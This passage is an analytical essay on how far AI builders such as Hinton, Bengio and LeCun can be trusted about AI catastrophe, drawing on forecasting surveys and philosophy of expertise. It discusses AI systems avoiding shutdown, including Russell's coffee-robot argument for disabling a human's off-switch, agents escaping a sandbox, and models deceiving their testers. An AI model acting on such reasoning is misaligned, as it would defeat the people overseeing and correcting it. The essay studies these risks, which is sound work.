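In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, chosen because they disagreed, of 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours.

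The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. "Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which AI systems ran everything and people lived comfortably wouldn't count. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention after GPT-4 came out, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap.

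The main task was to find *cruxes*, questions on which the two sides differed and whose answers would change their overall verdicts. The participants wanted cruxes that events would settle by 2030. To see how one works, take a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The two possible estimates have to average out to what she believes now:

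0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they didn't, she would already have a reason to change her mind. A good crux should bring the two sides closer on average, after weighting each answer by how likely it is.

One of the best questions the group found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both sides thought the question was important, but for the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow their disagreement by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

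The figure is so small partly because the sceptics gave a "yes" only about a 1% chance. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a "yes" would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, which is still far below 20%. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got out of a sandbox, which meets only part of this question's criteria.

The two sides nearly agreed about the long run. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, and the sceptics gave 30%. They disagreed about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

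The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was also readier to trust an argument with many steps. Neither starting point is a finding about AI, and it's hard to think of an experiment on a neural network that would show which one to use.

### The panel in 2026

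The institute now also runs a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the general public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so that researchers can follow how opinions change and eventually score them. The survey is a better source on builders than the tournament because it records what kind of expert each panellist is. The panel's second round, reported in *Wave 2* (2025), had 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at think tanks. Even if every computer scientist and industry professional were a builder, builders would be only 43% of the experts.

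Forecasters in that round estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Comparing the computer scientists' and economists' forecasts on this question from the summer of 2025 would be a small but fair test of whether building AI helps people predict such advances.

By the spring of 2026 the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts expected a model to reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take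 a human expert eight hours in 2030, and the superforecasters expected this in 2028. Even if the experts had an advantage in 2022, the superforecasters, who are generalists, seem to have caught up by following the results.

Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. They expected the longest task a model could do at that success rate to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

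The ninth round, in May and June 2026, was about disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

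In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Even the 10% is a bit lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 for a disaster of the same size, although those were different people and nobody asked them to assume a particular rate of progress. The 10% also refers to something much less bad than extinction, since humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population.

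The institute's summary gives one median for all the experts on this question, so it doesn't show whether the computer scientists were more worried than the economists. It also leaves out the superforecasters' answer. It gives both groups' answers on a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put that at 70% and the median expert at 62%, so superforecasters evidently don't dismiss every prediction of disaster.

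The experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This was a much more drastic step than many people expected so soon, but it didn't count because the models were already out, which shows how much a score can depend on a definition.

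### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025

At least one recent forecast of AI progress was close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. The actual score was 40.7%. The survey's median forecasts were about 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

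AI experts have forecast AI capabilities modestly better than superforecasters have. None of these scores covers a catastrophe, so nobody, builders included, has a record of forecasting one. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts will have scored better on another question about capabilities.

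## Which questions about catastrophe a builder can answer

Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, later told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat cancer. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses him as an example of an expert who passes judgment outside his field.

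Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, so builders who want us to trust their judgment need to give another reason. They usually say that their skill at building AI also helps them judge its risks. Linus Pauling presumably thought his skill in chemistry carried over to medicine when he promoted high doses of vitamin C for cancer, but the Mayo Clinic's trials of the treatment found no benefit.

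### A question that belongs to several fields

Ballantyne defines a field by its questions. An expert needs enough of the relevant evidence to answer those questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret it well. *Epistemic trespassing* is when an expert in one field passes judgment in another where they lack the evidence or the skills. He objects to people holding confident opinions about other fields, but not to their looking into them.

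Pauling's mistake is easy to see because chemistry and medicine are different subjects. The same mistake is harder to notice with what Ballantyne calls *hybridized questions*, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. One of his examples is what killed the dinosaurs, a question that takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography to answer. A geologist who answers it from geology alone is trespassing, perhaps without realising it. A question can be hybridized even if only one field has taken it up, so AI catastrophe wouldn't become a computer science question even if only computer scientists discussed it.

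AI catastrophe is both a technical and a political question. Someone could know everything about how a network learns to resist shutdown and still not know whether a government would notice in time. The best evidence on that is how governments have handled earlier dangers, and interpreting it takes a historian's skills.

Ballantyne thinks an expert who recognises that a question spans several fields should either learn the other fields or confidently answer only the parts within their own. For example, when scientists claimed that free will is an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of the science to judge what it showed. An expert can also make conditional claims. A builder might say that a system trained in a certain way will probably learn to cheat if nobody intervenes, and leave it to others to say whether anyone will intervene.

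### How far building helps with each part

| Question | How far building helps | Evidence from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| How capable will AI become, and when? | Somewhat | AI experts beat superforecasters on test scores, but ChatGPT took Bengio by surprise and LeCun underrated language models |
| What aims will training give it? | A good deal, for today's methods | Barto's field showed him that learning from reward can produce harmful behaviour nobody expected |
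| Will safety methods work? | A good deal, if the builder also does safety research | Christiano worked out how RLHF could fail, while LeCun wrote only a few sentences on what his guardrails would contain |
| How will people and institutions act? | Very little | Hinton misjudged how hospitals and insurers would respond to software that reads scans |
| Would the outcome be a catastrophe? | Not at all | Sutton and Hinton both expect AI may overtake us, and only Hinton minds |

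Staff at the leading companies can answer some questions about institutions that other builders can't, because they know how their colleagues think, but this knowledge is little help in understanding Congress or the Chinese government.

Builders have been better at judging which capabilities AI will gain than when it will gain them. This is a serious weakness because timing was also the main disagreement between the concerned and sceptical forecasters who looked for cruxes.

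Ignorance about one step can also make an overall estimate very uncertain. Suppose a builder knew that four of the five steps each had exactly a 70% chance of going badly, so the chance of all four going badly was 0.7^4, or about 24%. If she knew nothing about the fifth step, institutions, and any chance from 10% to 90% seemed reasonable to her, her total could be anywhere from 2.4% to 21.6%.

A builder who argues that AI won't cause a catastrophe has an easier task, because it is enough to be nearly certain that one necessary step won't happen. Ballantyne accepts in principle that trespassing on another field is harmless if evidence from the expert's own field settles the whole question. He doubts that this happens often, because people would have little reason to keep arguing about a settled question. LeCun's claim that language models are a dead end would be a start, but he also hopes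 to build human-level AI by another route, so he still needs to show that his own design would be safe.

### The argument for transfer

Psychologists have studied when skills carry over to new tasks. In a 1941 experiment that Ballantyne describes, boys at a school in Cincinnati fired BB guns at a small target under water. Light bends at the surface, so the target wasn't where it appeared to be. The experimenters explained this to only one of two groups, then changed the depth. The boys who understood the principle needed fewer shots to hit the target at the new depth.

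A defender could say that builders are like the boys who understood refraction. Builders know why training on a faulty score teaches a system to exploit the fault, so they can adjust their expectations when the next system is larger or has a different task. Someone who has only read about past failures may not know which details mattered.

Builders can also spot scenarios that are technically impossible. For example, a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and needs a lot of specialised hardware to run at a useful speed, so it couldn't hide on a phone. But it could still copy itself to a rented data centre, and ruling out one route to disaster is little evidence against the others. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) writes that people who dismiss the danger commonly make the error of finding a flaw in one scenario and concluding that there is nothing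 to fear.

The laureates' record is another reason to trust them. Dylan Bowman's 2023 post *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* gives them credit for being right about neural networks when most AI researchers weren't. Bowman would give less initial weight to researchers whose approaches achieved less, whether they worry about AI, like Judea Pearl, or don't, like Melanie Mitchell.

Having backed the right method is a fair reason to prefer a laureate to a researcher who backed the wrong one, but it doesn't help in choosing between Hinton and LeCun, because they backed the same method.

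### The argument against transfer

The boys in Cincinnati could apply the principle of refraction easily because they used the same guns on the same sort of underwater target soon after learning it. Ballantyne notes that if the new task had involved a liquid with different properties, they might not have done as well. Similarly, what developers have learned from building current systems may not apply to a system much more intelligent than they are.

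Psychologists are often pessimistic about how well skills transfer between less similar tasks. Ballantyne cites a study of Brazilian children who could do the arithmetic for selling peanuts and corn in the street but couldn't solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school. Training a network and predicting how rival governments will handle it are much less alike than street arithmetic and school arithmetic.

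Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. In another study, schoolchildren read that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and had to say how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number. One boy answered 36 and explained that adding is what you do in problems like this. Machine learning researchers usually work on questions with numerical answers, so they may treat a request for the probability of doom as another one.

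Yampolskiy calls builders the "wrong experts". He says knowing how to develop AI doesn't mean knowing how to make it safe, just as someone who knows all about cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He wrote this about people who dismiss the risk, two years before Hinton and Bengio began warning of extinction, but his argument applies equally to builders who are worried.

Cement chemistry has almost no bearing on where a building's exits should be, but the way a network learns directly affects what aims it acquires. An AI builder is therefore less like a cement chemist than a structural engineer, who can predict which floor of a burning building will collapse first but not whether the people inside will panic.

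Bowman also argues that the laureates were right partly for the wrong reasons. They chose neural networks because brains contain neurons, but backpropagation bears little resemblance to learning in a brain. Bowman thinks networks probably succeed because their high-dimensional representations, which are long lists of numbers, can capture many kinds of similarity at once. If so, the laureates' success with neural networks is weaker evidence that their other predictions will be right.

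A reader of the post objected that brains may work well for the same reason, in which case imitating them was a sensible way to find it. That is a good reply, since Hinton could argue from the example of brains without knowing why they are so capable. But the example gives no guidance about systems that go well beyond a brain.

Bowman's other complaint is that the three are no longer at the cutting edge. In 2023 he counted only one big paper from any of them in five years, on a method called SimCLR, so the researchers who build the latest models must know more about the details. This is a reason to ask those researchers instead, but not a reason to stop asking builders. Bengio and LeCun have both published new designs, but today's leading models don't use them.

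### When a hunch is worth trusting

An experienced builder may also have intuitions about these systems that are hard to put into an argument. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein had studied people whose intuition works. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

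Some hunches are very good. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers went through specific cases with them and identified a range of cues the nurses had been using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that such skill requires a situation with regular patterns and a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The nurses had both, but people who make long-range political forecasts have neither. In a 15-year study, Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at these forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. To show why such forecasting is hard, Kahneman and Klein ask readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler,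 Stalin and Mao had been female.

Builders are well placed to learn about training because they can change a setting and often see within hours whether the network's error is falling faster. A builder's hunch that one design will learn better than another is therefore worth taking seriously. But nobody has seen an AI takeover, and builders would need to see hundreds to learn the early signs.

Professionals are normally skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise*; weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail. People can't easily tell when a task is outside their skill, because their confidence doesn't reliably drop, and Hinton was as sure about radiologists as he had been about neural networks.

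Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true. Safety testing could mislead builders in a similar way, if they see a hundred good results and come to trust a system that behaves well only in tests.

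All of this is about hunches. A person with a good enough theory can sometimes calculate the probability of something that has never happened.

### The atmosphere and the hydrogen bomb

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, asked whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and fusing more nuclei until the fire spread around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

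The fire can spread only if the reactions release energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. The physicists therefore compared the two:

safety factor = energy lost to radiation / energy gained from reactions

If the factor is 1.5, the air loses 150 units of energy for every 100 it gains, so it cools and the reactions stop. Edward Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculations in 1946 and concluded, as quoted by Inside Science, that the losses exceed the gains at any temperature. According to Time, Hans Bethe, another of the project's physicists, told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

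Physicists could work out whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere because their theory covered the question. Even when they assumed the worst about quantities they hadn't measured, they calculated that the fire would go out. The air also couldn't adapt to what they did. But a good theory doesn't guarantee a correct calculation. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release the equivalent of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. The bomb released the equivalent of about 15 million tonnes because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

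Robert Oppenheimer and Teller both understood the physics of the hydrogen bomb extremely well, but that knowledge couldn't settle whether the United States should build it. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists that advised the US government against a rush to develop the new weapon, while Teller campaigned for building it. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, so the dispute was less about whether the bomb would work than about whether the Soviet Union would build one anyway, whether having one would make Americans safer, and whether anyone should own a weapon with no upper limit on its destructive power.

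The question of AI catastrophe is mostly like the dispute about the hydrogen bomb, because it too involves competitors who may not show restraint and a judgment about what is worth risking. Questions about an AI system's aims and about safety methods ought to be more like the question of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but builders don't yet have the theory to calculate the answers. They can predict fairly well how far a network's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but they can't derive from this what the network will try to do.

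Perhaps the nearest equivalent is the proof about reward tampering that Bengio cites, but nobody knows how closely real systems resemble the proof's ideal maximiser, whereas the physicists knew what air is made of. An AI system may also respond to the people studying it. Bowman concludes that nobody is an expert on the future of AI in the way that physicists were experts on what an atomic bomb could do. That could change if a builder found something like the safety factor for AI that held up under the worst assumptions. We would then have a strong reason to trust that builder about whether the system was safe.

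### In defence of crossing boundaries

Some philosophers think Ballantyne is too quick to call people trespassers. *Epistemic neighbors* (Watson 2022) gives the example of a family doctor who tells patients that there is no evidence that vaccines cause autism. She isn't a virologist or an epidemiologist, but she seems the right person to say it. Neighbouring fields share some competence, and Watson argues that crossing between them often isn't trespassing. In this sense, builders work in a field that neighbours safety research but not diplomacy. That closeness helps explain how Bengio could move into safety research in a couple of years.

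In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who decides the boundaries of expertise. He argues that experts are mostly people who recognise one another as experts, and that such a group can occupy a subject without knowing much about it, which he calls "epistemic squatting". Chemists can prove their expertise by making useful things happen with chemicals, but people who write about religion or literature have no comparable test.

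This is a serious challenge to the claim that builders are the wrong experts on AI catastrophe, because it raises the question of who the right ones are. Safety researchers have spent more than two decades on the arguments and now have experiments as well, but they have no record of correct forecasts of catastrophe either. Levy (2024) says in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that people who judge questions outside their own field are usually much less reliable than that field's experts, but that we should make an exception when there are clear signs that the field is corrupt, such as a bad record. We can't check safety research for that sign, because it has no record on catastrophe.

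Smith also thinks outsiders do a lot of good. The mathematician John von Neumann contributed to economics, and the physicist Richard Feynman helped explain the Challenger disaster. Smith cites a study in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make safety gear more comfortable, so that people would wear it. Each group's ideas for the other groups' gear were more original than its ideas for its own.

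The study is a good reason to welcome builders' ideas about safety, but a weaker reason to rely on their estimates of the risk. Skaters can try on knee pads designed by a carpenter and discard them if they don't work, but nobody can test an estimate of the probability of extinction in time for the result to be useful.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, accept that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think outsiders nearly always lack a sense of whose opinions to take seriously and when to be cautious about disagreeing. People acquire this sense through long experience in a field. A builder could read the best-known books on AI risk in a month without learning which of their arguments safety researchers have since dropped. Bengio relied heavily on safety researchers' work when he changed his mind, and then spent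 years among them. LeCun says that many people in AI safety have an agenda, which makes it hard for him to learn from them whom to trust.

### The listener's side

Ballantyne is mainly concerned with the trespasser's own beliefs. Experts who realise they have strayed outside their field have a reason to be less confident. But many never realise it, and they still seem to be doing something wrong. DiPaolo (2022) wants to explain these cases too, and thinks trespassers abuse their authority as experts because they neglect how vulnerable their listeners are. A listener who can't judge the arguments has to rely on the speaker's standing, and may not notice that the speaker has moved outside their expertise.

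Watson agrees with DiPaolo that we needn't worry about an uncle who is a fine engineer but talks nonsense about politics at dinner, because he isn't using his engineering to win the argument. Hinton's opinion of what China will do would be equally harmless at dinner. But when a television presenter introduces him as a godfather of AI, viewers can't easily tell which of his remarks come from his research.

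Builders can avoid most of this by telling people which of their claims rest on their work. Hinton has done so to some extent for his percentages, and Bengio for the risk as a whole. LeCun did the opposite when he contrasted people terrified of AI with people who build it. That contrast encourages listeners to trust builders on every subject, including governments.

### Who else is there to ask?

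Nobody's expertise covers most of the question of AI catastrophe, so if builders kept quiet about everything outside their field, it isn't clear who could speak instead. A historian of arms control can't tell whether a training method will produce a deceptive model, and a moral philosopher has no special insight into when superintelligence will arrive. Superforecasters have caught up with AI experts on timelines, but they did it by following builders' results.

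*Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts in other fields should normally defer to epidemiologists, but that COVID-19 was unusual enough to change this. Speaking outside one's field, which would be irresponsible in a debate about vaccination, could be a duty when the danger was new. AI catastrophe would be newer still, so Hinton and Bengio can reasonably think they ought to speak, though a duty to speak doesn't make their estimates more accurate.

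Ballantyne suspects we have to trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests we should never do it alone. An expert can ask a colleague in the other field whether an answer sounds right. Ballantyne compares this to an easement, a legal right to cross someone else's land. Hinton could ask specialists on Chinese policy about his claim that China wouldn't pause, since they would know what evidence there is for it. He would still have to choose which specialists to ask, and Ballantyne admits that an outsider can't easily tell whether a colleague is representative of her field.

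A company could also bring the different experts together before it trains its next model. Kahneman and Klein recommend an exercise called a premortem, in which team members imagine that their project has ended in disaster, take two minutes to write down why, and then read out their reasons. A builder might write that the model learned to deceive its testers. A former regulator might write that someone reported the deception to the government, but nobody read the report. The exercise would give the company a list of ways to fail, but someone would still have to judge how likely each one was.

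## Why eminent builders reach opposite verdicts

LeCun and Bengio have been arguing about AI catastrophe in public since 2019, and Hinton joined in after he left Google. They are old friends who know each other's views well, so they would probably have cleared up a misunderstanding by now. Three of these exchanges show what they disagree about, which varies between exchanges.

### A robot that fetches coffee

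In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence brings no drive to dominate. When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, a commenter objected that staying in operation and gaining power are useful for almost any goal, and that LeCun had never addressed this. Stuart Russell then made the same point with a short mathematical argument. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

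In his example, a robot gets a reward of, say, 1 for fetching coffee and no reward for anything else. A human may switch it off first, with probability p, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Leaving the button alone gives an expected reward of 1 − p and pressing it gives 1, so pressing is better even if p is one in a million.

LeCun made five replies. First, he argued that the robot would no longer have a reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. Second, only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Third, competent designers would also include a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved. Fourth, even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, as people are to viruses. Fifth, a second machine built only to neutralise the first would always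 win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The first reply does not protect someone who gets in the way before the coffee arrives, and some tasks, such as making as much money as possible, never end. The second is better, because if the designers add a penalty of 100 for harming a human, pressing the button scores −99 and the robot does not press it. Russell answered that designers would have to get all such terms right, and that he saw no hope of working out the correct objective in advance and installing it. The fifth reply works only if the second machine is itself safe. Bengio pointed out that this machine would carry weapons and could also have the wrong aims.

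Zador compared the murderous robot to someone who has to find two numbers that add up to 4 and picks 642 and −638, a valid but strange solution. Russell had shown only that disabling people is the best plan for some objectives, and Zador was asking how common those objectives are. Nobody in the thread tried to find out. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout says they should have been debating this question, namely how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan or that a system learns to do it.

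The most revealing part of the argument was about Facebook, where LeCun worked. Russell said companies give powerful systems the wrong objective all the time. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that a clever company had chosen a bad objective for a system that reached billions of people, while LeCun took it as proof that people notice bad objectives and replace them. Both were right, so the crux is whether people would manage to correct the objective of a much more powerful system. LeCun came close to saying this himself. He thought everyone could agree that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective and that people must therefore be able to change it. He and Russell disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with a bad objective that nobody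 could change.

Knowledge of deep learning put builders in a better position than Russell's other readers to see a weakness in one proposal. LeCun suggested that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives, much as one network in a generative adversarial network scores the images that another produces. Bengio, who helped to develop these networks, replied that such scoring networks tend to be biased. If the scoring network stops learning, the other network ends up producing only one kind of image that scores well.

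LeCun also said Russell's argument would matter only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to design superintelligent machines were foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. Seven years later he told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He can hold both opinions because he doesn't believe those labs are on the way to superintelligence. But those labs build the most capable systems in existence, and he thinks they have been careless with them, which makes it harder to rely on designers' good sense.

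Bengio mostly acted as referee in 2019. He thought a solution was reasonable to expect but not certain, and wondered if the others disagreed partly because LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell would not. Two people could agree on those odds and still disagree about whether to be alarmed, since a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths in a world of about 8 billion people.

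### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, LeCun and Bengio debated the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Bengio spoke for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead the call for a pause in AI development. LeCun spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

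LeCun's side narrowly won the debate. Karl von Wendt reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that 67% of the audience supported the motion beforehand and, by the organisers' final count, 64% did afterwards. The voting system had failed and people voted later by email, so the change may mean nothing.

Steven Byrnes, the critic of LeCun's design, thinks the two sides were partly talking past each other. In *Munk AI debate* (2023), he writes that LeCun denied there was an existential risk because engineers will solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compares this to an observer saying that fires rarely spread across a whole city nowadays. The observer is right because the fire chief does what her job requires and thinks about that risk constantly.

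That can't be the whole disagreement, because LeCun put the risk at about that of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark took to be one in 100 million. Timing doesn't explain it either, because according to Byrnes, both LeCun and Bengio thought human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years.

Byrnes thinks the crux is LeCun's belief that he knows roughly how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. Shortly before the debate, LeCun told The Hub that he had a potential solution, that nobody had built it, and that "we don't know if it works". A moment later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." Much of the rest of his case depends on this design. For instance, he argued that good people would use more powerful AI to stop bad people who have AI. Byrnes points out that this fails if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI do what good people want.

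LeCun also argued that people would not build AI if they found they couldn't make it safe. He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which engineers considered seriously in the 1950s and governments abandoned as too dangerous. But the same governments built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, because each feared what its rivals would do if it had none. Whether AI is more like the cars or the warheads depends on institutions.

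Mitchell reached the same verdict as LeCun, but for a reason he rejects. She thought AI would remain far below human level for the foreseeable future and, according to Byrnes, that LeCun's own research programme would fail. If LeCun was right about that programme, her main reason for calm was false. At most one of their arguments can therefore be sound, which matters to anyone who counts them as two experts against the motion.

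Von Wendt first reported that Bengio put the probability of an existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop, who were asked about superhuman AI. Von Wendt had reported an answer to the first of the five questions as an answer to all of them.

### "Equally qualified experts"

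The third exchange, in late 2023, was less friendly. LeCun asked experts who didn't believe AI threatened human extinction to speak up, and Bengio argued with him in the comments, according to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is*. In a 29 October post reproduced by DailyAI, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would suit them, and told Hinton and Bengio's side that they were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, went further, saying that big technology companies were lying about some of the risks, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*.

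When LeCun called the risk of an AI takeover minuscule, Hinton replied that LeCun was giving a great deal of weight to his own opinion and minuscule weight to the opinions of many equally qualified experts. LeCun answered that those experts' assumptions were wrong.

Hinton was relying on what philosophers call the *equal-weight view* of disagreement between peers. A peer is someone who has the same evidence as you and is as good at assessing it. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has reason to think the other made the mistake, so each should treat the two answers as equally likely until they have checked.

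An expert can dismiss a peer's answer if it is absurd, as when a friend says her share of a $200 bill is $450. LeCun seems to think the fear of extinction is a mistake of this kind. But saying that the worried experts' assumptions are wrong only repeats his disagreement with them. He needs a reason to doubt their judgement that doesn't assume he is right. He has offered one for some company executives, who he thinks are wrong to expect that superhuman AI will arrive soon and resemble today's language models. This reason works less well against Hinton and Bengio, because Hinton's argument about copies applies to any digital network, and Bengio's argument about goals applies to any capable system with goals.

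The equal-weight view also requires Hinton to take LeCun seriously, and he may already do so. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Hinton's independent assessment of the risk is above 50%. That suggests his usual estimate of 10% to 20% makes some allowance for colleagues who are less worried.

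Even someone who accepts the view will find it hard to apply. Take 15% for Hinton and one in 100 million for LeCun. The ordinary average is 7.5%. But a person could also average the odds, by multiplying them and taking the square root:

√(0.15/0.85 × 1/100,000,000) ≈ 0.00004

That is about 0.004%, and the ordinary average is nearly 1,800 times as large. Forecasters use both methods, and the advice to give each expert equal weight doesn't settle which to use.

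The laureates' opinions also count for less together because they didn't form them separately. LeCun worked with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s, Hinton reviewed Bengio's master's thesis, and all three spent years defending neural networks against the same critics. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that a laureate is three times as likely to warn of danger if it is real. One warning raises her estimate to 25%. A second raises it to 50% if the second laureate reached his view independently, but leaves it at 25% if he is only repeating the first. Bengio's warning falls somewhere between these cases, since he had his own reasons for expecting progress but borrowed Hinton's argument about copies.

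LeCun disagrees with Hinton about the risk of AI catastrophe, though he learned the same methods from some of the same people. As late as 2022, both told VentureBeat that critics were wrong to say deep learning had hit a wall. So whatever persuaded Hinton the following year wasn't evident to everyone with his training.

### One number out of five

Two people can put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and at almost nothing without disagreeing much about AI. Each figure in this table is invented and gives the chance that a step goes badly, given that the earlier ones have.

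| Question | Builder A | Builder B | Builder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI become capable enough? | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Will training give it dangerous aims? | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Will safety methods fail? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Will people and institutions fail to stop it? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Would the outcome be a catastrophe? | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| All five | 10% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Builder B agrees with Builder A about everything except the AI's aims, and estimates the risk at one-fiftieth of A's figure. This is roughly LeCun's position if we suppose that engineers will build AI the way he proposes and choose its aims.

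Builder C makes the same forecasts as Builder A. Both think there is an 11% chance that people will lose control, and they differ only about whether that would be terrible. This is how Sutton can be calm, though his forecasts are much more dramatic than Builder C's. He thinks succession is inevitable, so he might put the first four figures close to 1, and his total would still be only about 5%.

However, a large gap between two verdicts can come from several disagreements rather than a single crux. A fourth builder who answered 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 would arrive at 0.13%, lower than Builder B, without being more than 80% sure of anything. Persuading her about aims alone would still leave her far from Builder A.

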